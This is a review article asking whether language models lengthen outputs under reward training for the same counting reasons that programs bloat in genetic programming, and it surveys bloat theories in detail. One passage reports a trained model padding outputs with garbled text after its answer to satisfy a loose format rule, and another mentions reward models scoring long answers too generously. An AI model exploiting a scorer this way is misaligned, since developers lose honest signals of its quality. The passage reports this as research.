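# Do Language Models Write Longer Under Reward Optimisation Because More Long Outputs Score Well?

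## Background: rewards, variable-length outputs and the question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write longer answers after developers train them on a reward, a numerical score for each answer. Some of the extra length comes with better answers, but some adds very little. In the early 1990s, researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by roughly imitating natural selection, noticed that their programs also kept growing without getting any better. One explanation from that field is that at any given level of quality there are far more long programs than short ones, so a search that ignores length will mostly find long ones. Reward training is also a kind of search among outputs of many lengths, so the same counting argument might explain why answers grow. Whether it does depends on how a model produces text and how training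 changes the model.

### How an output gets its length

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop stops when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a preset maximum length (*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, 2025).

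The end token has a probability at each step, like any other token, so nothing outside the model fixes an output's length below the maximum. If that probability were the same value h at every step, outputs would average 1/h tokens, and lowering h from 1/500 to 1/1,000 would double their average length. In real models, h is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher after a finished answer. Still, training will lengthen outputs if it makes stopping less likely or favours words that open a new stretch of reasoning ("wait", "alternatively"), even when length is not part of the objective.

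Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat each token as an action and the end token as the action that closes the episode. A checker then gives the whole text a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 if it does not. The other tokens earn no reward by themselves.

### Training on a reward

Reward training begins with a model that can already write, called the starting model. Developers copy it and adjust the copy's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The copy being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs.

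Where quality is a matter of taste, the scores come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's judgements about which answers are better. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic checker instead. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the examples of a symbolic verifier and a unit-test suite, which is a set of small tests that code must pass.

In each round, the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and an update rule uses the ratings to change the weights. The simplest such rule, which *Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets out, moves the weights in the direction that makes each sampled output more likely, in proportion to its reward. Most current methods replace the raw reward with the output's advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues,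 2026) builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method in which the baseline is the average score of the outputs sampled for the same prompt. If four outputs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the two correct outputs get a positive advantage and become more likely, while the two wrong ones become less likely. If all four score 1, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the weights.

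Developers often add one or two further terms to the objective. A KL penalty is a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from the starting model's. With β for the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where the KL divergence is the average, over outputs from the policy, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model would rarely have produced. Practice varies a good deal here. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of reward training on models of up to a trillion parameters, used a β of only 0.0001 in its first stage and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, omit the penalty against a reference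 model.

An entropy bonus is a term that rises as the policy spreads its probability over more outputs, or over more candidates for the next token. Its usual purpose is to keep the policy from concentrating too early on a few ways of answering.

### Genetic programming

Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, whereas reward training has a single policy. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) describe the standard procedure in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*. It starts with randomly generated programs, usually written as trees. For instance, the formula max(x + x, x + 3y) is a tree with "max" at the root and x, y and 3 at the tips. The computer runs each program, compares its behaviour with the desired behaviour and records the result as a number, called the program's fitness.

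Fitter programs then have a better chance of becoming parents. A common selection method draws a few programs at random and keeps the best one. Crossover makes a child by replacing a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another, while mutation changes a random part of a single parent. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. In their standard form, crossover and mutation can both change a program's size.

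Evolved programs also tend to contain code that has no effect, either because it never runs or because the program discards its result. For example, adding 0 × (any expression) to a formula doesn't change its output or its fitness. Every solution therefore has a huge number of longer versions that work equally well.

Poli and colleagues report that average program size typically stays roughly level for some generations and then climbs fast, usually with no matching rise in fitness. They define bloat as growth without a significant gain in fitness. They exclude growth that the task requires, because the random programs at the start are often too small to solve anything. The same caution applies to language models, since a longer attempt at a proof may just be a better one.

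### What happens to length under reward training

The best-known case of growth is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards, starting directly from a base model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report that the model's "thinking time" increased steadily throughout training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. *Ring-Zero* reports a similar pattern at a larger scale, with reward and output length rising together over the first 2,800 steps. The growth in length there was not entirely spontaneous, because the developers were also raising the maximum length, doubling it every 800 steps from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 over the first stage.

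In the smaller of the two *Ring-Zero* models, which has 104 billion parameters, the extra length looks more like bloat. Runs with a maximum of 32,000 tokens produced outputs nearly twice as long as those from runs with a maximum of 16,000, with only a marginal gain in reward. Li and colleagues call growth in length without a proportional gain in quality "length inflation" and describe it under both reward models and automatic checkers.

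Outputs do not always lengthen, however. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* contrasts DeepSeek's result with its own runs on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, in which the median output length fell during training whether the rewards were clean or deliberately noisy. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, gave longer outputs when it trained on a mixture of two problem sets, but its outputs collapsed in length when it trained on only one of them.

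So the choice of problems affects output length. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) notes that training pipelines often drop the problems that a model nearly always solves. The remaining ones need longer chains of reasoning, and outputs grow longer over training, even where a short solution would do. But reward training does not always lengthen outputs, so an explanation of growth has to allow for runs in which they shrink and for the effect of the data.

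### The counting argument

Langdon and Poli (1997) argued in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that, after a while, search in genetic programming mostly finds new programs with the same fitness as the existing ones. They reasoned that a given solution has many more long versions than short ones, so a search without a length bias should find the long versions more often. *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, a book chapter on the same phenomenon, extends the claim to any unbiased search technique whose solutions can vary in length. Language-model outputs vary in length, so at face value the claim covers them too.

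Nobody appears to have worked the argument out in full for language models. Reconstructed for them, it has three premises:

1. Many more outputs exist at greater lengths.
2. The fraction of outputs that score well does not fall fast enough with length to cancel this.
3. The search has no length preference of its own.

If all three hold, outputs should drift towards greater length, whether or not the longer ones are any better.

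The first premise is simple arithmetic. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible outputs by V. Let s(L) be the share of outputs of length L that score well, counting each output once. The number of good outputs then grows with length as long as

s(L+1) / s(L) > 1/V.

This is a very weak requirement. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the share of good outputs could drop by 99.99% with each additional token and their number would still rise tenfold each time. For evolved programs, the share levels off at large sizes, which easily meets the requirement. The premise fails only when the scorer is strict. For example, if a checker accepts only the word "Paris" immediately followed by the end token, exactly one good output exists, so there are no good outputs of greater length to drift towards.

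One run in *Ring-Zero* accidentally tested something close to this. Its format rule required tags around the reasoning but set no condition on what came after the answer. Output length rose sharply while the reward stayed flat, and the developers found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. This text resembles the ineffective code in evolved programs, because a great many different endings would have satisfied the rule equally well. The problem stopped under a stricter rule, which gave credit only if the end token followed the final tag. The counting argument fits this result, but the loose rule may simply have given the model no reason to learn to stop. The recipe's first stage also used an update rule that gives long outputs more weight, so we can conclude little from this run.

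The premise that the search has no length preference is the hardest to carry over. The reward itself can be neutral. Ayoub and colleagues point out that when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of success, regardless of length. In one of their toy problems, two policies always succeed but take an average of 3.2 and 3.8 steps, and both earn exactly 1. The quicker policy earns more only when the reward shrinks a little with each step. At a discount factor of 0.9, it earns about 0.79 and the slower one about 0.75.

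But the search can be biased towards some lengths even when the reward is neutral. A KL penalty ties the policy to the starting model, including the lengths that model tends to produce. A maximum length works against long outputs, because an output that runs into it may never reach its answer, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* offers this as a possible reason why its models became briefer. The search also differs from genetic programming, where mutation and crossover produce programs of new sizes in every generation, even when all the parents are equally fit. A plain policy update has no such source of variation, and it leaves the policy unchanged when all the sampled outputs earn the same reward, because their advantages are zero.

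Counting each output once may also be wrong for a language model, because the model gives outputs different probabilities. A million long outputs can together be less probable than one short one. Training depends on the rewarded share at length L, written q(L), which is the probability that an output sampled from the model earns the reward, given that it has length L. Unlike s(L), q(L) gives most weight to the outputs the model is likely to produce.

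A rising length curve is therefore weak evidence for the counting argument, especially since at least three other explanations don't depend on counting. Longer outputs may receive higher rewards, either because hard problems take more working or because a reward model scores long answers too generously. The update rule may favour length through how it weights tokens in long and short outputs, an effect that *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* separates from reward-driven changes. Or habits learned on some prompts may spread to others, as Wu and colleagues propose for models that become wordier on easy problems while learning to solve hard ones.

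## The counting argument in genetic programming

Langdon and Poli developed the counting argument on a standard test problem, the Santa Fe ant. The task is to find a program that steers a simulated ant along a twisting trail of 89 food pellets on a 32 by 32 grid. The ant can move forward, turn left or turn right. Programs combine these actions with Prog2 and Prog3, which run two or three subprograms in order, and with IfFoodAhead, which runs one of two branches depending on whether the next square holds food. Fitness is the number of pellets the ant eats before time runs out. A program's length is the number of actions and functions in it, so IfFoodAhead(Move, Left) has length 3.

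### From a stalled search to longer programs

Early in a run, the programs are poor and improvements are easy to find, but improvements later become rare. In runs that Langdon describes in a tutorial on the field, the best fitness stays the same in most generations. By this stage, nearly all new programs are worse than their parents or equally good, and selection removes most of the worse ones. The survivors lie on a plateau, a set of programs with the same fitness. Selection does not favour any of them over the others, so the population's make-up depends on which of them crossover and mutation happen to produce. If most programs on the plateau are long, the average length should rise.

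Most programs on the plateau are long because a good program can be padded with code that never runs, and there are far more long pieces of code than short ones. If a good ant program contains IfFoodAhead(Move, Left), the Move can be replaced with IfFoodAhead(Move, X), where X is any program. The inner test only runs when there is food ahead, so X never runs and the ant behaves exactly as before. There are three choices of X with length 1, about 2.6 million with length 11 and almost 383 million with length 14.

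Langdon and Poli compared runs in which fitter programs had more children with runs in which fitness played no part, and concluded that fitness-based selection caused the growth. Most possible programs are long, whether or not they are any good, but crossover and mutation do not draw from the set of all possible programs. They alter programs already in the population, and standard crossover adds about as much code as it removes, on average. Without selection, then, there is no particular reason for the average length to rise. Selection removes the children that have lost something important, and if those children tend to be short, the average length of the rest goes up.

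### Price's equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in the average of any trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts. For program length, let L be the length of a program, w the number of children it has, w̄ the average number of children, and d the average difference in length between its children and itself. Then

change in average length = Cov(w, L) / w̄ + average of (w × d) / w̄.

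The first part is the selection term. Its covariance, Cov(w, L), is positive when longer programs tend to have more children. The second part is the transmission term, which covers any change in length as parents produce children.

Suppose a population has four programs with lengths 10, 10, 30 and 30, and they have 0, 1, 1 and 2 children. The average length is 20, but the average parent length, counting each parent once per child, is 25. The selection term is therefore +5. If crossover also makes each child 2 shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −2 and the children's average length is 23.

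Langdon applies the equation to tournament selection, which draws t programs at random and keeps the best. In a population of p programs, ranked from 1 for the worst to p for the best, the program with rank r wins on average about t × (r/p)^(t−1) tournaments per generation. In tournaments of seven, the best program wins about seven times and the median program about 0.11 times, so even a modest link between rank and length can change the average length quickly. When crossover has no size bias, the transmission term averages about zero, and the covariance alone should predict the growth. Langdon checked this over 50 runs in which programs had to fit a sixth-degree polynomial, and found that the covariance accounted for the change in average length from one generation to the next.

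The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why longer programs have more children. But it rules out one simple version of the counting argument. If every program in the population has the same fitness, chance decides each tournament, so the expected covariance is zero and selection has no expected effect on length. A population entirely on a plateau therefore has no selection pressure towards length, however many long programs the plateau contains. For selection to make programs grow, some children must have lower fitness than the plateau, and these must be shorter, or come from shorter parents, than the children that stay on it.

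This is a realistic worry for very large programs. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved some programs to more than a hundred million nodes. In some periods, every program behaved identically for tens or hundreds of generations, which suggests a limit to bloat.

### Counting the ant's solutions

The counting argument also requires the number of *good* programs to grow with length. Langdon and Poli counted them for the ant in *Why Ants are Hard* (1998) by running every program of the shorter lengths. At length 11 they found 12 perfect programs, which eat all 89 pellets. All 12 are versions of one design. Two of its turns can each go left or right, and the cycle formed by the three parts of its outermost Prog3 can start at any of the three, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 versions.

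There are too many longer programs to run them all, so they sampled at random and reported the search effort, the number of random programs needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one solution. We can use this to recover s, the share of programs that are perfect. The probability that N random programs all fail is (1 − s)^N, or roughly e^(−sN), and setting this to 0.01 gives s ≈ 4.6/N. The reported efforts were 450,000 programs at length 18 and 4,900,000 at length 500.

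| Length | Programs | Perfect programs | Perfect programs per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,554,416 | 12 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 13,712,490 | 48 | 3.5 |
| 13 | 71,521,461 | 470 | 6.6 |
| 14 | 382,794,984 | 2,676 | 7.0 |
| 18 | about 3.3 × 10^11 | about 3.4 million | about 10 |
| 500 | about 2.7 × 10^382 | about 2.5 × 10^376 | about 0.94 |

The last two program counts come from counting the possible trees. Multiplying each count by the share of programs that are perfect gives the number of perfect programs beside it.

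Between lengths 18 and 500, the share of programs that are solutions falls about elevenfold, while the number of programs grows by about 371 orders of magnitude. The number of solutions therefore grows by about 370 orders of magnitude. It would have stayed constant only if the share had fallen almost sixfold with each additional node.

Most of that fall comes at the shorter lengths. Langdon's tutorial gives slightly lower efforts for the same two lengths, 400,000 for length 18 and 4,700,000 for length 500, and also gives 1,200,000 for length 25 and 2,700,000 for length 50. On these figures the share drops almost sevenfold between lengths 18 and 50 but less than twofold between 50 and 500, so it seems to be levelling off.

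### Fitness at great lengths

If the share of good programs levels off in general, the growth in solutions is not specific to the ant problem. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) looked for the same pattern in trees of logical operations such as AND and OR. A tree's fitness was the number of input combinations for which it gave the right answer. They covered all 256 functions of three true-or-false inputs and four problems with six inputs. For the three-input functions, they ran every tree with up to 13 nodes and sampled ten million trees at each of several greater lengths.

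A tree needs some minimum length to compute a given function. Above that minimum, the share of trees that compute a difficult function rises quickly with length and then stays roughly constant. Easy functions are common among short trees, and their share falls before it levels off, as does the share of trees that solve the ant problem.

Langdon and Poli caution that 261 problems, including the ant problem, are not enough to prove a general rule. Sampling also provides little information about very rare solutions. One of their problems was to decide whether an even number of six inputs are true. With the standard operations, about 90% of the trees got exactly 32 of the 64 cases right, which is no better than guessing, and ten million samples at each length included no perfect program. For that problem, the experiment shows that the share of mediocre programs is stable, but it cannot show whether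 the share of solutions is stable too.

The proof is for linear programs, which are lists of instructions that a machine carries out in order. The contents of the machine's memory after each instruction depend only on that instruction and the contents before it. Running a random program is therefore a Markov process, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. If random instructions can lead from any state of the memory to any other, and at least one instruction can leave the memory unchanged, a standard theorem shows that the probability of each final state approaches a fixed limit as programs get longer, whatever the starting state.

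Langdon illustrates this with a machine that has two one-bit registers, or memory cells. Its eight instructions apply AND, NAND, OR or NOR to the two registers and store the result in one of them. If both registers start at 0, the probability that both are 0 is 1/2 after one random instruction, 3/8 after two and 5/16 after three. The probability approaches 1/4, and each further instruction halves the gap.

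To extend the result from outputs to fitness, Langdon treats each program as a lookup table from all possible inputs to outputs, and proves that the distribution of these tables also converges for linear programs. Fitness depends only on the table, so the distribution of fitness converges too. For trees, Langdon's tutorial refers to a proof in Langdon and Poli's book *Foundations of Genetic Programming* (2002).

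The proofs do not guarantee that the limit is reached at short program lengths. On a machine whose only instructions are to count up, count down or do nothing, the necessary length grows exponentially with the number of bits of memory. Machines built on AND, NAND, OR and NOR can reach the limit with much shorter programs. With 64 bits of memory and 8 bits of output, Langdon's bound for the distribution of outputs is about 200 instructions.

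### Most very long programs ignore their input

A limit can exist without containing anything useful. In *How many Good Programs are there?*, Langdon (2002) modelled non-recursive programs and found that most of them compute constants, giving the same output whatever the input.

Another of Langdon's small machines shows why. It has a single one-bit register, which holds the input at the start and the output at the end. The instructions are CLEAR (store 0), SET (store 1), TOGGLE (flip the bit) and NOP (do nothing). A CLEAR or SET anywhere in the program permanently erases the input. A random program of length L contains neither with probability (1/2)^L, so at length 20 the output depends on the input in only about one program in a million. In the limit, half of all programs always return 0 and half always return 1.

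Ordinary instructions lose information in a similar way. If an AND returns 0, the result doesn't show which of its inputs was 0. Langdon (2018) explains in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* that a machine with m output bits has 2^m possible constants, and that a long enough program almost certainly computes one of them unless something protects the inputs.

This is a problem for the counting argument but doesn't refute it, because the number of good programs can still grow while their share goes to zero. The one-register machine has 4^L programs of length L, of which 2^L depend on the input. Each additional instruction doubles the number of input-dependent programs but halves their share of the total.

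The problem largely doesn't affect trees. Their inputs are at the tips, where nothing can overwrite them, and a long random tree usually has a few inputs close to the root, where they strongly affect the result. Linear programs behave more like trees if the machine prevents instructions from overwriting the inputs.

Langdon also studied reversible programs, whose instructions never lose information. In the limit, as these programs get longer, every function the machine can compute becomes equally likely, but this doesn't help much in finding a particular function. One test problem was the six-multiplexor, which uses two of its inputs to choose which of the other four to pass on. For circuits without spare memory, the share of perfect solutions was about 3 in 100 million at five gates and about 10 in 100 million at ten gates, then fell towards a theoretical limit of about 5 in 10^20. So short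 programs can be far more likely to work than long ones even when the share approaches a stable limit.

### Why more neighbours have the same fitness

A search moves by small changes, so it also matters how many of a good program's neighbours, the programs that differ from it in a single node, are equally good. None of the neighbours of the ant's shortest solutions, which have length 11, eats more than 36 pellets, and most eat fewer than 24. Solutions up to length 14 are almost as isolated. In longer programs, the number of neighbours with the same fitness rises by about 1.5 for each added node, according to Langdon's tutorial.

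On the one-register machine, for example, nothing before the last CLEAR or SET in a long random program can affect the output. On average, only about two instructions matter, however long the program is. If you change one instruction at random in a program of length 1,000, the chance of hitting one of them is about 0.2%. Langdon finds that, in general, the effect of a single change on a linear program's output shrinks at least as fast as 1/L as the program's length L grows, although the guarantee may only apply to extremely long programs. The effect on fitness need not shrink. On a machine that can only flip bits or do nothing, for example, it is the same at every length.

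These neighbours also supply the link between length and reproductive success that was missing from Price's equation. If a long parent's children are more likely to keep its fitness, its descendants are less likely to fall off the plateau. The same observation underlies a rival theory, in which long programs spread because their useless code protects them from damage.

### Adding code compared with removing it

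Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, count the harmless additions to a linear program. Suppose the machine has four registers, and the program's answer is the final value in one of them. Adding a last instruction that writes to any of the other three doesn't change the answer. If there are n possible instructions, about 3n/4 are therefore harmless at the end, and adding k of them gives about (3n/4)^k longer versions of the same program. Huang and colleagues also count additions at other positions and derive lower and upper bounds on the number of versions. Both bounds grow at least in proportion to n^k when k is fixed and n increases.

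The count also suggests that most long solutions are short solutions with padding. A program that computes x + 1 in one instruction and fills the rest of its length with useless ones is much easier to find than one that spreads the same sum over two working instructions. Langdon's results are consistent with this. Among the long programs that do not compute constants, most compute simple functions.

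Huang and colleagues then argue that adding an instruction is more likely than removing one to keep a program at least as close to a solution, and that this causes bloat. One step of the proof looks too weak for that conclusion. It relies on there being only a small *absolute* difference, between neighbouring lengths, in the share of programs at a given distance from a solution. Shares of 10^−6 and 10^−9 differ by less than a millionth, even though one is a thousand times the other.

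Their experiment is more persuasive. They evolved populations of 256 programs for 200 generations, with mutations that added and removed instructions equally often, and average length grew on all four of the curve-fitting problems they show. Some of this growth may have been useful, since the programs started with only 5 to 20 instructions and the shortest solution to one of the problems needs 11. Longer random programs had larger average errors on the same four problems, so fitness was not independent of length over the range they tested.

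### When the number of solutions is the wrong quantity

A search with "no length bias" could mean two things. It could mean a search that is equally likely to land on any program, in which case nearly all the programs it visits will be among the longest available. It could also mean a search that is equally likely to add or remove code, like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The counting argument works much less well for this second kind of search.

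Suppose a program changes by one random instruction at a time, with equal chances of an addition and a removal, and the search accepts a change only if fitness stays the same. Moving from a program to one particular longer version requires picking the right instruction out of n, while moving back only requires removing that instruction, so the step up is n times less likely than the step down. But there are n times as many programs at the greater length, so the two factors cancel. In the long run, the time this search spends at each length is proportional to the share of programs of that length that lie on the fitness plateau, rather than to their number.

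In the one-register machine, the programs that return their input unchanged contain only NOPs and an even number of TOGGLEs, and their number doubles with each additional instruction. A random addition preserves the function only if the new instruction is a NOP, which has a probability of 1/4. A random removal preserves it only if the removed instruction is a NOP, and about half of the instructions in these programs are NOPs. Removals therefore preserve the function about twice as often as additions, so the programs tend to shrink, even though the longer ones vastly outnumber the shorter ones.

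In a search like this, sustained growth needs a share that hardly falls as length increases. The very weak condition from the background section, that the share should not fall by a factor of more than V with each token, is not enough. The ant nearly meets the stricter condition, because its share is almost flat beyond length 50. A search that spent its time between lengths 11 and 500 in proportion to the share would still spend most of it above length 50, because most of those lengths are above 50. But it would get there by wandering, with no strong push towards length. The levelling-off of the share therefore supports the counting argument more than the huge number of solutions does.

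### The shapes of evolved programs

Real genetic programming lies somewhere between these two kinds of search, and the shapes of the trees it produces give some evidence for the counting argument. Most binary trees are straggly. Trees with k two-argument functions have an average depth close to 2√(πk), so a typical tree with 1,001 nodes is about 79 levels deep, whereas the most compact has about 10. If a population drifts towards the most numerous kinds of program, its trees should become straggly as they grow.

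That is roughly what happens. In Langdon's runs, populations began with bushy trees, moved towards the typical depth for their size and then grew along that line. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* likewise reports that a simple random-walk model predicts the shapes of evolved programs. The match is imperfect because Langdon's populations stayed on the bushy side of the line and explored much less than half of the possible shapes.

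However, the counting argument does not explain how fast programs grow. With standard crossover, trees gained between 0.5 and 2.2 levels per generation, depending on the problem. Typical size is proportional to the square of depth, so if depth grows steadily, size should eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. In nine of ten long runs on a fourth-degree polynomial, the population bloated, and the fitted exponent rose from about 1.0 to 1.9. On the six-multiplexor it reached only 1.5 after 600 generations, as more and more tournaments were between equally fit programs. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* also describes new operators that produce considerably less bloat, although the space of possible programs is the same.

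## Other explanations of program growth and the experiments between them

A new crossover operator can reduce bloat without changing which programs exist, so growth must depend partly on how the search moves from one program to the next. The main alternatives to the counting argument all concern this movement. According to the protection theory, crossover and mutation damage long programs less often than short ones. Removal bias is the idea that removing code from a program is riskier than adding it. According to the crossover bias theory, crossover keeps producing tiny programs, which selection discards, so the average size of the survivors rises.

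### Protection from damage

Standard crossover picks a random node in a program and replaces the branch there. If e of the program's L nodes affect its output, the chance of picking one of them is e/L. Suppose two programs each have 20 nodes that affect their output, but one has 40 nodes in total and the other has 200. Crossover picks one of those 20 nodes 50% of the time in the shorter program and 10% of the time in the longer one. If every such pick ruins the child, 90% of the longer program's children keep their parent's fitness, compared with 50% of the shorter one's.

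Langdon credits this idea to Andrew Singleton in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*. The advantage matters most late in a run, once improvements are rare. The argument also depends on long parents tending to have long children.

The best evidence comes from the very long runs on the six-multiplexor, in which Langdon measured how much of each tree had any effect. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which only 111 affected the output, so a random crossover point would land on one of them about 0.7% of the time. Much of the remaining code lay below "constants", branches that return the same value for every input, such as (x AND NOT x), which is always 0. Most changes below a constant don't alter its value, so they don't affect the rest of the program.

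Over 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code below a constant, and about 0.4% of the resulting children lost fitness. About 40% of the children from the other crossovers lost fitness. The inert code therefore protected these programs very effectively.

Sean Luke tested whether programs grow because inert code protects them from damage by crossover. He marked the code that could not affect a program's result and stopped crossover from choosing points inside it, so it no longer gave any protection. The amount of inert code fell, but the program trees kept growing because they accumulated redundant code that did contribute to the result, such as steps that cancel each other out. Protection by inert code was therefore not the only cause of growth in those runs.

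The theory also depends on how many changes the operator makes. If mutation changes each node independently with probability p, working code of size e survives with probability (1 − p)^e. This probability doesn't depend on the program's length L, so inert code gives no protection.

### Removal bias

Terence Soule proposed removal bias as a second cause. Suppose a program contains an inert branch of 7 nodes. A crossover inside that branch can remove at most 7 nodes, but it can insert 7 or 70 without doing harm. Removing more than 7 nodes means cutting into working code. So even if crossover adds and removes equal amounts on average, the harmless crossovers add more than they remove. Children that have shrunk are therefore less fit, on average, than children that have grown, which is the link between length and reproductive success that Price's equation requires.

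Soule supported this with two modified forms of crossover. In the stricter form, a child entered the population only if it was fitter than its parent; otherwise a copy of the parent took its place. With this form, programs hardly grew. The looser form also admitted children exactly as fit as their parents, and programs grew substantially, though less than with standard crossover. Protection should matter little under either rule, because a parent whose child is damaged is copied into the population anyway. Soule therefore concluded that something else was causing the growth.

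This is a good argument against protection as the sole cause, but it doesn't favour removal bias over the counting argument, which predicts the same pattern because the looser rule lets programs move along a plateau and the stricter one doesn't. Luke also objected that the stricter rule copies so many parents that it may only be slowing evolution down.

The six-multiplexor runs allow a more direct comparison between removal bias and protection. In a typical run, Langdon recorded 6,695 children that were less fit than their parents, both of which had perfect fitness. About 51% of these children were smaller than the parent that supplied their root node, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. Removal bias predicts this asymmetry, but 90% of those parents were smaller than the population average, usually by far more than the amount of code that crossover had removed. The damaged children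 were short mainly because their parents were short, so protection contributed much more to growth at this late stage than removal bias did.

### Crossover bias

Crossover moves code between programs without changing the average size, but it does change how sizes are distributed around that average. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where the distribution ends up if selection plays no part. For trees in which every function takes a arguments, the probability that a program contains n functions approaches

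Pr(n) = (1 − ap) × C(an + 1, n) × (1 − p)^((a−1)n + 1) × p^n.

Here C(an + 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from an + 1, the program's total number of nodes. The average program size in the population determines the constant p.

When functions take two arguments and programs average 27.3 nodes, p is about 0.397. One program in eight then has a single node, 29% have five nodes or fewer, and about half have 15 or fewer. A minority of very large programs keeps the average at 27. Poli and colleagues could not prove the formula in general, but their evidence for it is strong. In one test, they started with 100,000 trees of exactly 31 nodes and applied crossover for 500 generations, and the resulting sizes closely matched the prediction.

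Tiny programs rarely solve anything, so in a normal run selection removes most of them. If it removed every program with five nodes or fewer from the example above, the rest would average about 37 nodes. Crossover would then produce tiny programs again, but from a population with a higher average size, and the next round of selection would raise the average further.

Dignum and Poli (2008) used this theory to predict that a limit on program length, meant to prevent bloat, would speed it up at first. In *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, they found that such a limit makes crossover produce even more short programs, and in their experiments bloat was faster for the first 10 or 15 generations. Neither protection nor the counting argument gives any obvious reason to expect this early speed-up.

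The theory applies only if short programs are unfit, which depends on the problem. *The impact of population size on code growth in GP* (Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi, 2008) refined this condition: bloat should occur only if short programs are less fit than long ones in a sample that favours fit programs, as a real search does. The paper also predicted that small populations would bloat more slowly, because they cannot contain programs of every relevant size. Experiments on two standard problems supported the refined theory.

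The limiting distribution is a problem for the counting argument because it shows that crossover samples the possible programs very unevenly. In the example with an average of 27 nodes, a given single-node program appears about once every 16 crossovers, while a given 21-node program appears less than once every 77 million. There are vastly more 21-node programs, but each is so much less likely to appear that their number does not make the population's programs longer.

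Crossover bias cannot be a general explanation of bloat, though, because programs can also bloat when mutation is the only source of variation.

### Searches with and without a population

Langdon (1998) separated the effect of the operator from the effect of competition between programs. The task was again the Santa Fe ant. One search method evolved a population, while the other three kept a single program and repeatedly tried changes to it. Hill climbing accepts a change unless it makes the program worse, and strict hill climbing accepts only improvements. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that make the program worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

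Each method ran with two kinds of mutation, both of which replaced one branch of a program with new code. The "unbiased" kind sampled new trees without regard to length, so it tended to produce large ones, because most possible trees are large. The "length-neutral" kind did not tend to make programs longer or shorter.

Programs bloated under the unbiased mutation. With the length-neutral mutation, bloat disappeared from simulated annealing and both kinds of hill climbing, but it persisted in the population. Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes: operators without a length bias tend to sample bigger trees, and competition within a population favours longer programs because they usually reproduce more accurately.

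The single-program searches give the clearest evidence on how much growth the greater number of long solutions can cause by itself. The ant problem has vastly more long solutions than short ones whichever mutation the search uses, but this caused growth only when the mutation operator sampled new code in a way that reflected the difference in numbers. This fits the earlier distinction between a search that can land anywhere in the space of programs and one that is equally likely to add or remove code.

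Protection against damaging changes explains why the population behaved differently from the hill climber. When a change damages a hill climber's only program, the search discards the damaged copy and tries again, so fragility slows the search but doesn't eliminate the program. In a population, the descendants of less fragile programs replace the fragile one.

A mathematical result about hill climbing supports the same conclusion. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) studies a search that inserts, deletes or relabels random leaves of a tree with equal probability and accepts any change that does not reduce fitness. In its MAJORITY problem, each leaf is a vote for or against one of n variables. A variable counts towards fitness if it has at least one vote for it and no more votes against it than for it.

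Padding is very easy here, because an extra vote in favour of any variable never does harm, so the number of perfect trees increases exponentially with size. Starting from a tree with T leaves, the search still finds a perfect tree in an expected number of steps that is at most proportional to T log T + n(log n)³. If the search always prefers the smaller of two equally fit trees, the time is proportional to T + n log n. When T is about the same as n, bloat can therefore slow the search by at most a factor of roughly (log n)². In the version that changes one leaf per step, the bound on the number of steps also limits the tree's size, since the tree can gain at most one leaf each time.

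The analysis by Doerr and colleagues ends when the search reaches a perfect tree, so it doesn't rule out growth afterwards. The counting argument should apply most clearly then, since no further improvement is possible.

### Evidence for and against drift

In 2002 Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn compared protection, removal bias and a third explanation, drift, which is their name for the counting argument.

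In their first test, Soule and Heckendorn added mutations that each changed a single node, which often damages a program but does not alter its size. Programs grew more with these mutations, as the protection theory predicts. The second test compared the amount of code that crossover removed or inserted with the change in fitness that followed. Removing larger branches tended to do more damage, whereas the size of the inserted branch had a much weaker relationship with fitness, as the removal bias theory predicts. Soule and Heckendorn took their results as support for both theories and as evidence against drift.

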